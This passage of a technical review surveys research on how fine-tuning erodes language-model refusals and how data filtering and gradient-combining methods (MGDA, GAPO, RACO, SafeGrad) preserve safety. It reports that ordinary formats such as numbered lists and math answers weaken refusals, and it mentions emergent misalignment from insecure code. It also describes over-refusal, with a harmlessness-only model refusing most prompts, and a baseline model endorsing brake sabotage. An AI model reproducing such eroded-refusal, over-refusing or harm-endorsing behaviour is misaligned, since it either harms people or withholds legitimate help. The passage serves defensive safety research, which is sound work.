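Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly and used several methods to score them and remove the highest-scoring 20%. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest with LoRA. LARF, the method in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), also compares activations, using layers chosen for their effect on refusals. The table gives the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests.

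| Filter | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| No filtering | 61.8 | 80.5 |
| Two-anchor rule | 52.0 | 71.5 |
| SEAL | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| LARF | 39.5 | 50.3 |
| DataShield | 32.5 | 47.0 |

Both activation methods beat both gradient-based ones and were faster. Scoring 10,000 examples took DataShield half an hour on one processor and LARF ten minutes, while the two-anchor rule took three and a half hours and SEAL took 40 hours on two processors. Zhang and colleagues argue that gradients are noisy and that using only the first ten tokens misses some of the damage.

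However, no filter brought the model near its original safety. After DataShield removed a fifth of Dolly, the attack success rate was still more than four times the original model's, so the damage does not come only from a small set of bad examples that a developer could remove. Zhang and colleagues got much lower rates (0.8% for Alpaca and 3.3% for Dolly) by training on just the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples, but they measured only safety, so it is unclear how well those models learned the task.

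The same experiments confirm that the two-anchor rule could not identify safe examples in Dolly, although it found damaging ones. The 1,000 examples it rated safest led to attack success rates of 55.5% on Llama-3, 31.5% on Llama-3.1 and 46.5% on Qwen2.5, compared with 37.0%, 21.5% and 26.8% for 1,000 random examples.

The figures for SEAL are less trustworthy. 16 of its 18 results are the same in the table for the highest-ranked examples as in the table for the lowest-ranked, which looks like a copying error. The results for filtering Dolly also have whole rows that are identical for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, so the Llama-3.1 figures above are probably the safest to use.

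### What the selected examples have in common

The examples these methods select often share a format. When He and colleagues used illegal activities as the anchor, 45 of the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples were requests for a list. With hate speech as the anchor, 32 of the 100 were arithmetic or unit conversions.

They tested whether such formats do damage by themselves. Training on 100 random list examples gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and 100 random mathematics examples gave 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random Alpaca examples. Then they rewrote the answers of random examples as lists, for instance by starting them with "1.", and the rate rose to 55.5%. The questions stayed the same, so the change of format must have caused the damage. A likely reason is that many refusals depend on the first few words of an answer, and training a model to begin with "1." makes an opening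 apology less likely.

The evidence on whether fine-tuning on math problems weakens safety is mixed. He and colleagues got an attack success rate of 41.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random GSM8K problems, while Cao and colleagues found that GSM8K left refusals mostly intact. Some of the difference may be because He and colleagues updated every weight of an older model, while Cao and colleagues used LoRA.

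Selecting the GSM8K problems with the lowest scores reduced the attack success rate to 19.4%. Accuracy rose from 18.4% to 19.2% with these problems and to 21.0% with random ones, so the first gain was less than a third of the second. He et al. call the accuracies similar, and with 500 test questions the difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for most other patterns is only correlational. In Tulu 3, Reddy and colleagues found that their filter more often removed failed attempts to run Python code, simple coding tasks and word problems solved step by step in prose. It more often kept explicit algebra and problems with differential equations. They suggest that direct answers may teach a habit of immediate compliance, but describe these patterns as "suggestive rather than established". The filter may have removed failed Python runs because they weaken refusals, or because they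 occur alongside something else that does. The experiments tested the removed data only as a whole, so the filter could also be wrong about these runs. Reddy and colleagues point out that one could remove only the failed Python runs, retrain the model and measure the effect.

Studies of Dolly disagree about which examples are risky, which shows why such tests are needed. Zhang and colleagues found that the riskiest examples were mostly brainstorming and open questions with long answers, while classification and questions about a given text were the safest. Bach and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that the damaging, large-gradient examples were classification and other short-answer tasks. This may be partly because scoring by gradient length mechanically favors short answers. But short answers can do real damage. When Guan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on random examples grouped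 by length, answers of fewer than four tokens made the model much more harmful, though its own answers also became very short. Long open-ended answers and very short ones could both weaken refusals, but in different ways, and each score would then identify only one kind.

### Transfer between models

Screening would take much less computation if a developer could score a dataset once and use the scores for every model. Reddy and colleagues' results are encouraging, since scores from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters helped models from three families. A study by He and colleagues also found some transfer. The 100 Alpaca examples chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat raised attack success in three other models above the level for random examples, but by less than in Llama-2-7B-Chat itself.

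| Model trained | Random examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0 | 66.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.9 | 43.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 34.2 | 48.8 |

Shen and colleagues report that a SEAL ranking learned with a 2.8-billion-parameter model also helps a different 7-billion-parameter model. When they kept 80% of the data, safety improved by 15.7 points with the ranking and 5.0 with random selection. When they kept only 20%, it improved by 14.5 points with the ranking and 15.2 with random selection. The ranking added nothing in that case, apparently because training on much less data was enough to improve safety.

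*DataShield* (2026) builds safe and unsafe subspaces from several safety-trained models and scores training examples by how well they match the models' consensus. It reports lower attack success across a range of target models.

Reddy and colleagues' test on insecure code is the clearest failure of transfer. Models trained to write code with security flaws sometimes start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues collected harmful answers from two such models and measured how similar the answers' gradients were to those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples.

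The AUC here is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so guessing would give 0.5. It was 0.604 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.865 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Before the insecure-code training, the AUCs for these models were 0.552 and 0.431. The useful signal therefore appeared only after the damaging training, too late for screening, although it could still help trace a problem to its source.

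When Reddy and colleagues exchanged the harmful answers, the AUC for the Mistral model fell only slightly, to 0.832. For Qwen it fell to 0.247, meaning secure code scored higher about three times out of four, so a filter based on that ranking would have removed the wrong examples.

Even the 0.865 may not be entirely due to harm. The misaligned Mistral model had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, and it wrote the harmful answers itself. It therefore probably assigns high probability to both the insecure examples and the harmful answers, which could make their gradients similar for reasons unrelated to safety. Repeating the measurement with the same model's harmless answers would test this, but Reddy and colleagues report no such comparison.

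### Similarity to the original safety data

All these methods take the safety training as given and choose the fine-tuning data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) instead took the fine-tuning task as given and asked whether refusals last longer when the original safety data are unlike that task.

They measured similarity with activations in a model that had no safety training. Starting from Llama-2 base models, they trained on ordinary conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, choosing those most similar to a later task, those least similar or a random set. They then fine-tuned each model on the task. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a classifier flagged as unsafe, and these are the results with 5,000 safety examples:

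| Model and task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, Samsum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 7B, openly harmful data | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B, Samsum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
| 13B, openly harmful data | 80.7 | 78.3 | 76.3 |

Models trained on the least similar safety data usually stayed safer, by three to ten points on the harmless tasks. Most of these gaps were small, and one result showed the opposite. The amount of safety data mattered at least as much. With all 7,700 safety examples, the 7B model's score after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 32.3%, lower than with any selection of 5,000.

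Hsiung and colleagues' result need not contradict the two-anchor rule, which treats similarity to refusals as a sign of safety, because they compared activations rather than gradients. Two texts can have similar activations because they share a subject or format, even when their gradients would push the model in different directions. Hsiung and colleagues also varied the safety data, while He and colleagues varied the task data. A provider with several safety-trained models could use Hsiung and colleagues' measure to choose one for a particular customer, then screen that customer's data with one of the other scores.

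## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness gradients in preference training

Projection and screening protect one objective while the model trains on another. A developer can also train a model to be helpful and harmless at the same time, using comparisons that record which of two responses is more helpful and which is less harmful. Each training step then produces two gradients, and the developer needs a rule for combining them.

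### Tension in reward models

Helpfulness and harmlessness can interfere with each other even before the language model starts training, in the reward model that scores its responses. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. They trained each of six base models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on the helpfulness data alone, the harmlessness data alone, and both together, using three random seeds each time.

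On held-out comparisons like those in their training data, the single-objective models picked the preferred response 69% to 75% of the time, while the mixed models did so 64% to 73% of the time. For all six base models, the mixed version was less accurate than either single-objective version. In the SmolLM2 family, the gap shrank from about six points at 135 million parameters to one point at 1.7 billion, so part of the conflict between the two objectives may come from limited model capacity. The GPT-2 family showed no such trend.

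The next table gives average accuracy on four outside tests, where guessing would score 50%. Each XSTest item pairs a refusal with an answer to the same prompt. Some of the prompts should be refused, while others are harmless and only sound dangerous. The adversarial column averages four LLMBar tests in which the worse response looks better on the surface.

| Training data | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should respond | AlpacaEval Easy | LLMBar adversarial |
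|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7 | 5.8 | 17.8 | 67.0 |
| Helpfulness | 11.5 | 91.4 | 87.4 | 26.9 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 | 88.4 | 27.0 |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude from the last column that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to misleading responses. A simpler explanation is that the two single-objective models rank responses in nearly opposite orders. The harmlessness model usually picked the worse response on AlpacaEval Easy, an ordinary test of instruction following. If it tends to give lower scores to responses that look helpful, it will do well on any test where the better-looking response is wrong.

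Joint training also looks better on XSTest than on overall accuracy. The harmlessness model almost always favored refusals and the helpfulness model favored answers, so each averaged about 52% over the two columns. The mixed model averaged 75% and was the only one that distinguished between the two kinds of prompt.

Joint training badly weakened some refusals. On dangerous requests, accuracy was 95.8% for the harmlessness model and 41.6% for the mixed one. The balance of the data may explain some of this drop, since HH-RLHF has nearly three times as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones.

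Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the source of the tension by selecting the 10% of neurons most active on each objective's data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets spread over the layers in the same way. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

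The study then copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-objective model into the mixed model. On harmlessness tests, the two sets of activations tended to change accuracy in opposite directions, with an agreement score of −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, both scores were close to zero. This is some evidence that the objectives compete for the same neurons, but the study did not measure gradients, and very active neurons may matter for almost any task.

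### The minimum-norm rule

One way to avoid a mixed reward model is to train one for each objective and combine their gradients later. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced in 2012, looks for a step that improves every objective. With $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the gradients of the helpfulness and harmlessness losses, it finds the weighted average with the smallest length:

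$$\min_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \|\alpha g_1 + (1-\alpha) g_2\|.$$

If the minimum is zero, the model is at a Pareto-critical point and training stops. Otherwise, a small step against this average lowers both losses. When both gradients receive some weight, the two losses fall by the same amount.

For the gradients (2, −1) and (0, 1) from the two-weight example, the shortest average is (0.5, 0.5), with $\alpha = 0.25$. Its inner product with each gradient is 0.5, so both losses fall by $0.5\eta$.

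Equal progress becomes a problem when one gradient is much longer than the other. Suppose the gradients are (10, 0) and (0, 1). Their shortest weighted average is about (0.10, 0.99), which points almost entirely along the small gradient. Both losses fall by $0.99\eta$, although a step along the first gradient alone would lower the first loss by $100\eta$. A small gradient often belongs to an objective that has almost converged, so MGDA can end up mostly following the objective with the least room to improve. If that gradient reaches zero, training stops, no matter how much the other objective could still improve.

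### Rescaling the gradients

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, address this imbalance with a method called GAPO. It divides each gradient by a power $p$ of its length and then applies the minimum-norm rule to the results:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p}.$$

When both gradients have nonzero weight, each loss now falls in proportion to its gradient's length raised to the power $p$. The table shows this for the gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1).

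| Rule | Update direction | Fall in first loss | Fall in second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | (0.10, 0.99) | $0.99\eta$ | $0.99\eta$ |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | (0.5, 0.5) | $5\eta$ | $0.5\eta$ |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | (0.10, 0.01) | $0.99\eta$ | $0.01\eta$ |

With two objectives and $p = 1$, both gradients have length 1 after rescaling, so by symmetry the minimum-norm step always gives each a weight of one half.

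*MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) criticizes this normalization for discarding all magnitude information and so treating converged and unconverged objectives identically. The gradient of a nearly converged objective may be mostly sampling noise, and dividing it by its length gives that noise as much influence on the update as the other objective has. The paper instead uses rescaled gradients to choose the weights, then applies those weights to the original gradients.

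Storing a full gradient for every objective takes a lot of memory, so Li and colleagues compute the weights from the last layer's gradients only. The guarantee that both losses fall then covers only the last layer. This matters because Cai and colleagues found that the cosine between safety and general-knowledge gradients changed sign from one group of attention heads to another.

A second version, P-GAPO, lets the user choose the balance between objectives. It uses the update $\lambda_1 \hat g_1 + \lambda_2 \hat g_2$, with $p = 1$ and weights that add up to 1, instead of solving the minimum-norm problem. This is still a weighted sum of gradients, but dividing each gradient by its length changes how much each weight affects the update.

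### GAPO's results

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used one public model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The table gives average scores on 8,210 test prompts, with the harm score's sign reversed so that higher is better in every column.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
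|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Training on one objective alone severely damaged performance on the other, and the harmlessness-only model refused most prompts. Both versions of GAPO scored higher than MGDA and Fast RL on both objectives, so they dominate those methods in this table however the two scores are scaled. Neither version dominates the other. Safe RLHF, which maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, hardly changed harmlessness, probably because the starting model was already close to the limit.

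Fast RL is the closest method in the table to an equal-weight baseline, but it starts with equal weights on the two rewards and then adjusts them during training. The table therefore cannot show how much GAPO gains over the simplest alternative, a fixed equal-weight sum.

The missing baseline matters more because the paper's appendix gives a different update from the main text. In the appendix, the weights from the minimum-norm problem multiply the original losses, not the rescaled ones. With two objectives and $p = 1$, both weights are always one half, so this update is the same as training on an equal-weight sum of the losses. If the code follows the appendix, the best-balanced result in the table came from plain linear scalarization. The main text's formula would instead rescale the losses, and the paper does not resolve the discrepancy.

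The scoring models also supplied the training rewards, so a high score may partly reflect responses that exploit their quirks. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o compare responses to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 designed to provoke harmful answers. In this test, GAPO with $p = 1$ beat Safe RLHF and came close to each single-objective model on that model's own objective. It also clearly beat GAPO with $p = 2$, although the two had similar scores in the table.

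Li and colleagues compared P-GAPO with fixed weighted sums of the rewards at four weight settings. P-GAPO was mostly better when the helpfulness weight was 0.4 or 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods easily beat averaging the parameters of the two single-objective models. All these experiments used one base model.

### Correcting a weighted gradient

Reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives (RACO), by Chen and colleagues, works directly on preference pairs, with one DPO loss per objective. It adapts an earlier method, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad). Unlike MGDA, RACO starts from the user's preferences between the objectives, which the user gives as weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to 1. The user also sets a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. Each step runs as follows.

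1. Compute the gradient of each objective's DPO loss, $g_1$ and $g_2$.
2. Form the weighted gradient $g_0 = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$.
3. Find the correction weights $p_1$ and $p_2$, which also add up to 1, that minimize

$$\langle G_p, g_0 \rangle + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|, \qquad G_p = p_1 g_1 + p_2 g_2.$$

4. Reduce any correction weight that exceeds the user's weight for the same objective, so that $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$.
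5. Form $\tilde G = \tilde p_1 g_1 + \tilde p_2 g_2$ and update the weights with

$$g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}.$$

Without step 4, this is CAGrad with user weights. It finds the update within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of the weighted gradient that maximizes the smallest improvement across the objectives. Setting $c$ to zero gives the ordinary weighted sum.

Chen and colleagues added the clipping in step 4. They found that CAGrad could put most of the correction on an objective to which the user had given little weight. In their small example, two objectives weighted 0.05 and 0.95 disagree about both of two prompts. Their gradients are (1, −1.76) and (−1, 0.24), so the weighted gradient is about (−0.9, 0.14). CAGrad assigns correction weights of 0.69 and 0.31, and the resulting correction has a cosine of −0.46 with the weighted gradient. Clipping reduces the 0.69 to 0.05,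 which raises the cosine to 0.98.

The table gives the first loss, the second loss and their weighted sum, in that order. All three start at 1.41, 0.41 and 0.46.

| Rule | After 1 step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.47 / 0.37 / 0.42 | 2.87 / 0.06 / 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.39 / 0.39 / 0.44 | 1.77 / 0.19 / 0.27 |
| CAGrad with clipping | 1.51 / 0.33 / 0.39 | 2.19 / 0.12 / 0.22 |

On the first step, only the unclipped rule improved both objectives, which is the aim of this family of methods. The clipped correction pointed almost the same way as the weighted gradient, so it mainly lengthened the step. The longer step lowered the weighted loss fastest, but it also raised the first loss more than the plain weighted sum did. After 100 steps, clipping gave a compromise between the other two rules.

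Chen and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, clipping guarantees at least as large a one-step decrease in the weighted loss as CAGrad does. They also prove that the clipped method converges to a critical point of the weighted loss, but the proof assumes exact gradients, while training estimates them from small batches.

### RACO's safety experiments

For the safety experiments, Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences from BeaverTails. They used Llama 3.1-8B only for summarization. The two baselines were the plain weighted sum of the two DPO losses and AMoPO, which also trains on several preference losses without a reward model but does not correct for gradient conflict.

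GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's responses with each baseline's. Each cell below gives RACO's two win rates in percent, with the lower one first.

| Model | Helpfulness weight 0.5 | Helpfulness weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 50.6 / 59.0 | 53.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.4 / 64.5 | 53.6 / 54.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 47.0 / 48.8 | 54.8 / 63.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Base | 59.0 / 71.1 | 70.5 / 76.5 |

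RACO did best on the Gemma base model and when training favored helpfulness. With a helpfulness weight of 0.2, it won 63.9% and 78.9% of comparisons against the two baselines on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but fewer than half against either baseline on Gemma-3-4B-Instruct.

The test was small, probably 83 prompts, since every win rate equals a whole or half number of wins out of 83. With that many prompts, the margin of error is about 11 points, so a win rate needs to exceed roughly 61% to rule out a tie. Six of the 16 win rates in the table exceed that threshold, and none shows RACO clearly losing.

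Chen and colleagues also scored the responses with separate helpfulness and harmlessness models, at five weightings of the two objectives. They report that RACO gave a better trade-off in all four models. When training favored harmlessness, RACO's responses were slightly less harmless than the baselines' but much more helpful, which would explain why RACO won less often with a judge that puts harmlessness first. RACO therefore helped the less-favored objective at both ends of the range. A weighted sum with less extreme weights would also help that objective, though it might not match RACO's scores on both.

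In one published example, which used the Gemma base model and a helpfulness weight of 0.8, a user planned to sabotage someone's bicycle brakes. The model trained with AMoPO called this a great plan, while the model trained with RACO told the user not to do it and suggested talking to the person or reporting the behavior.

The constant $c$ needed tuning. Chen and colleagues used 0.4 for the Qwen instruction-tuned model, 0.7 for the Gemma one and 0.8 for both base models. The weighted-sum baseline has no such constant, so RACO had one more setting to fit to each model. Chen and colleagues tested clipping separately only on summarization, where it helped most with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and made little difference near 0.5.

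### Avoiding separate gradients

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, introduce PAMA, which approximates the minimum-norm rule without computing a gradient for each objective. PPO gives every token an advantage, a number that is positive if the response turned out better than expected. Different rewards produce different advantages, but for a given token they all multiply the same gradient of the model's probability. PAMA therefore chooses weights $c_i$ that minimize

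$$\Big(\sum_i c_i A_i\Big)^2,$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage under reward $i$. This takes a few operations, however large the model is.

PAMA first replaces negative advantages with zero. For a single token, the solution is then the smallest of its advantages. If a token has advantages of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, PAMA reinforces it with a strength of 0.2. If the harmlessness advantage is −0.5, the strength is zero. So PAMA makes a token more likely only if its advantage is positive for every objective, and it never directly makes a harmful token less likely.

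He and Maghsudi prove convergence to a Pareto-critical point, but this guarantee is weaker than it sounds because a zero in the calculation can also result from discarding the negative advantages. The model may then still have room to improve on the original objectives.

PAMA was tested on models ranging from GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, to Llama-2-7B. It beat a fixed weighted sum and an approximate version of MGDA, which was often unstable. However, the only safety experiment paired harmlessness with response length. A long, harmless response can be useless, so this experiment provides little evidence about the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness.

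Chen and colleagues ran CAGrad while updating every weight of models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, although He and Maghsudi call methods such as MGDA and CAGrad computationally infeasible for large models. With two objectives, the minimum-norm rule needs only three inner products, which take far less compute than the gradients. The main overhead is an extra backward pass and the memory for a second gradient.

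### Conflict in the preference labels

Some conflict is built into the training data. In Chen and colleagues' summarization data, which has 92,858 pairs, the objectives were quality and brevity, and in 60% of pairs the better summary was the longer one. The two DPO losses for such a pair are $-\log\sigma(z)$ and $-\log\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ measures how far training has moved the model toward the better summary. Their gradients are

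$$-\sigma(-z)\,\nabla z \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(z)\,\nabla z,$$

which point in exactly opposite directions. No rule for combining them can improve both losses on that pair. A weighted sum settles where $\sigma(z)$ equals the weight on quality, so a weight of 0.8 gives $\sigma(z) = 0.8$.

In RACO's summarization experiments, Chen and colleagues measured progress on each objective by averaging $\sigma$ of the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected summaries. On a pair with opposite labels, the two objectives' values sum to 1, so both averages can rise only if the model improves on pairs whose labels agree. With a quality weight of 0.8 on Llama 3.1-8B, RACO was the only method that improved both, so its gains on the agreeing pairs must have exceeded its brevity losses on the opposing ones.

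Better prompts may reduce the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) argues that the conflict arises because a prompt limits which combinations of rewards any response can achieve. Its method, MORA, finds prompts on which the model can earn only one kind of reward and rewrites them to involve several kinds. The paper reports gains of 5% to 12.4% on individual preferences when training on the objectives in sequence, and an average gain of 4.6% when training on them together.

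Pairs with opposite helpfulness and harmlessness labels can also differ greatly, as two examples in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) show. In one, a user asks for a senator's home address. The response that gives an address scores 10 points higher on helpfulness than a refusal and 45 points lower on harmlessness. In the other, a user wants to improve a phishing website, and both responses refuse. The one that also offers legitimate help scores 17 points higher on helpfulness and only 6 points lower on harmlessness. DPO uses only which response won on each objective, not the margin, so the two pairs have the same opposite labels. Filtering out every conflicting pair would also remove the phishing example, which could teach the model to refuse more helpfully.

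## Whether adjusting gradients controls the trade-off or moves the choice of weights

Given two objectives, SafeGrad, MGDA, GAPO and RACO all update a model using a combination of the same two gradients. A weighted sum does this too, but its weights are fixed. The other methods are worth their added complexity if they produce better models than well-chosen fixed weights would. Otherwise, they only replace the choice of weights with a choice of other settings.

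### Projection as a changing weight

When the gradients conflict, SafeGrad subtracts a negative multiple of the safety gradient from the task gradient, which is the same as adding a positive one. It then adds $\rho$ times the safety gradient. Collecting the terms gives

$$g_{\text{final}} = g_{\text{task}} + \left[\rho + \max\left(0,\; -\frac{\langle g_{\text{task}}, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\right)\right] g_{\text{safe}}.$$

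The expression in square brackets is a trade-off weight that SafeGrad recalculates at every step. In the two-weight example, this trade-off weight rises from 1 to 2, which is why SafeGrad's update matched a weighted sum with $\rho = 2$.

The increase depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their angle. Yi and colleagues measured an average cosine of −0.05 with 25% harmful data. At that cosine, projection adds 0.05 to the weight if the two gradients are equally long, and 5 if the task gradient is 100 times as long. Yi and colleagues do not report the lengths, so we cannot tell how much projection changed the weight. A large increase is plausible early in training, when the KL safety gradient is still short.

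Unlike a fixed weight, projection also guarantees that, to first order, every plain gradient step lowers the loss on the current safety batch, because the inner product of $g_{\text{final}}$ with the safety gradient is always at least $\rho\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2$. Training on a weighted sum can settle where the two objectives' weighted gradients cancel, whereas SafeGrad keeps lowering the safety loss until the safety gradient is zero.

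### A one-parameter example

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$. Its task loss is $\theta^2/2$, which is lowest at 0, and its safety loss is $(\theta - 1)^2/2$, which is lowest at 1. The gradients are $\theta$ and $\theta - 1$. Every value from 0 to 1 is a possible compromise, since any move within that range lowers one loss and raises the other.

Training on the weighted sum ends where $\theta + \rho(\theta - 1) = 0$, so

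$$\theta = \frac{\rho}{1 + \rho}.$$

A trade-off weight of 1 gives 0.5, a weight of 4 gives 0.8 and a weight of 99 gives 0.99.

SafeGrad gives safety priority over the task, so $\rho$ does not set the balance between them. Between 0 and 1 the gradients have opposite signs, and with only one parameter, projection removes the whole task gradient, leaving $\rho(\theta - 1)$, which moves $\theta$ toward 1. Training with a KL loss starts at the minimum of that loss, so suppose $\theta$ starts at 1. The safety gradient is zero there, so SafeGrad detects no conflict and takes a full task step. With a step size of 0.1 and $\rho = 1$, $\theta$ goes to 0.9, then back to 0.91, 0.919 and so on toward 1. A larger $\rho$ speeds up the return, but even with $\rho = 0$, $\theta$ would stay at 0.9 because projection would still remove the task gradient.

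This priority may reduce task performance only a little in a real model, which has billions of weights. Suppose a second weight $b$ affects only the task and adds $(b - 1)^2/2$ to its loss. SafeGrad and the weighted sum both train $b$ to 1. The methods differ only on the part of the task that conflicts with safety, where SafeGrad acts like a weighted sum with a very large $\rho$. In practice the priority is weaker, because SafeGrad estimates the safety gradient from small batches and Adam changes the direction of the step.

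OGPSA gives the same kind of priority to general ability. With a single reference gradient, its update is also a weighted sum, but the weight on the reference loss is negative whenever the two gradients agree. The update can therefore cancel improvements that a positive fixed weight would keep.

### Where MGDA, RACO and P-GAPO end

In this example, the starting model determines the trade-off, because MGDA stops at the first Pareto-critical point it reaches and every point from 0 to 1 is Pareto-critical. With small steps, a run that starts at 2 moves down to 1 and stops, a run that starts at −1 moves up to 0 and stops, and a run that starts at 0.3 never moves.

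*MGDA-Decoupled* trained a small Qwen model on four objectives and found that two variants of MGDA each did better on different objectives. The paper calls these trade-offs "inherent to the algorithms" because neither variant takes user preferences as input.

RACO uses weights chosen by the user. Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem means that it stops at a critical point of the weighted loss, as does training on the plain weighted sum. In the one-parameter example with a safety weight of 0.8, both methods end at 0.8, whatever the allowed value of RACO's constant $c$.

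A neural network's weighted loss has many critical points, so RACO may find a better one, but the theorem does not promise this. It doesn't promise faster training than the weighted sum either. The bound on the squared gradient is proportional to $1/(1 - c^2)$, so at $c = 0.8$, the setting for the base models, it is 2.8 times as large as for the weighted sum. (This is a worst case, and RACO may do better in practice.)

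P-GAPO, the version of GAPO that accepts user preferences, is a weighted sum in which each objective's weight is $\lambda_i/\|g_i\|$, the user's weight divided by the length of that objective's gradient. If the user weights two objectives equally and the first gradient is ten times as long as the second, the second objective gets ten times the weight of the first.

Dividing each gradient by its length gives both a length of 1, so the weighted gradients can cancel only if the user's weights are equal. With unequal weights, the update cannot be zero while both objectives have a nonzero gradient. In the one-parameter example, a safety weight of 0.6 moves $\theta$ to 1, and a safety weight of 0.4 moves it to 0.

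The next table shows where each rule ends, with small steps and exact gradients.

| Rule | Starting at 0 | Starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $\rho = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum, $\rho = 4$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| RACO, safety weight 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SafeGrad, any positive $\rho$ | 1 | 1 |
| P-GAPO, safety weight 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| P-GAPO, safety weight 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| MGDA | 0 | 1 |

Li and colleagues did get a range of compromises from P-GAPO, perhaps partly because their runs were finite and included a penalty for moving away from the original model. Noise may also contribute, because when sampling noise dominates a gradient, its normalized versions point in many directions and partly cancel on average. P-GAPO's trade-off may therefore depend on training time and batch size as well as the weights the user chooses.

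### SafeGrad's results for different values of $\rho$

SafeGrad's experiments are consistent with safety taking priority. With 10% harmful data, Yi and colleagues raised $\rho$ 200-fold, from 0.5 to 100. The harmful score fell from 4.4% to a low of 3.4%, and accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. In the one-parameter example, the same change in $\rho$ would move a weighted sum from 0.33 to 0.99.

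Both changes are small enough to be noise, although Yi and colleagues describe them as a clear trade-off. The harmful score comes from 1,000 prompts, so a one-point drop means ten fewer unsafe answers. Accuracy also fell by ten answers, out of 872.

Projection may not be the reason the results stayed flat as $\rho$ changed. Labeling film reviews may conflict so little with refusing harmful requests that a plain weighted sum would give equally flat results. The KL loss could also be responsible. Its gradient stays small while the model stays close to the original, so even a weight of 100 may have little effect.

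### The settings that remain

Methods that set the weights automatically have other settings, several of which also trade one objective against the other. In GAPO, raising the exponent $p$ from 1 to 2 made responses more helpful and less harmless on both of Li and colleagues' test sets. On the HH-RLHF prompts, the helpfulness score rose from 12.56 to 12.87 and the harmlessness score fell from 9.82 to 9.58.

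In OGPSA, the developer chooses the reference data, the number of directions and how often to recompute them. When Sun and colleagues averaged the helpfulness and truthfulness data into one direction instead of keeping two, the score for following instructions was 61.0 rather than 63.4, a difference close to the noise, and factual accuracy was about the same. Recomputing the directions very often had a larger effect, making the model safer but worse at following instructions.

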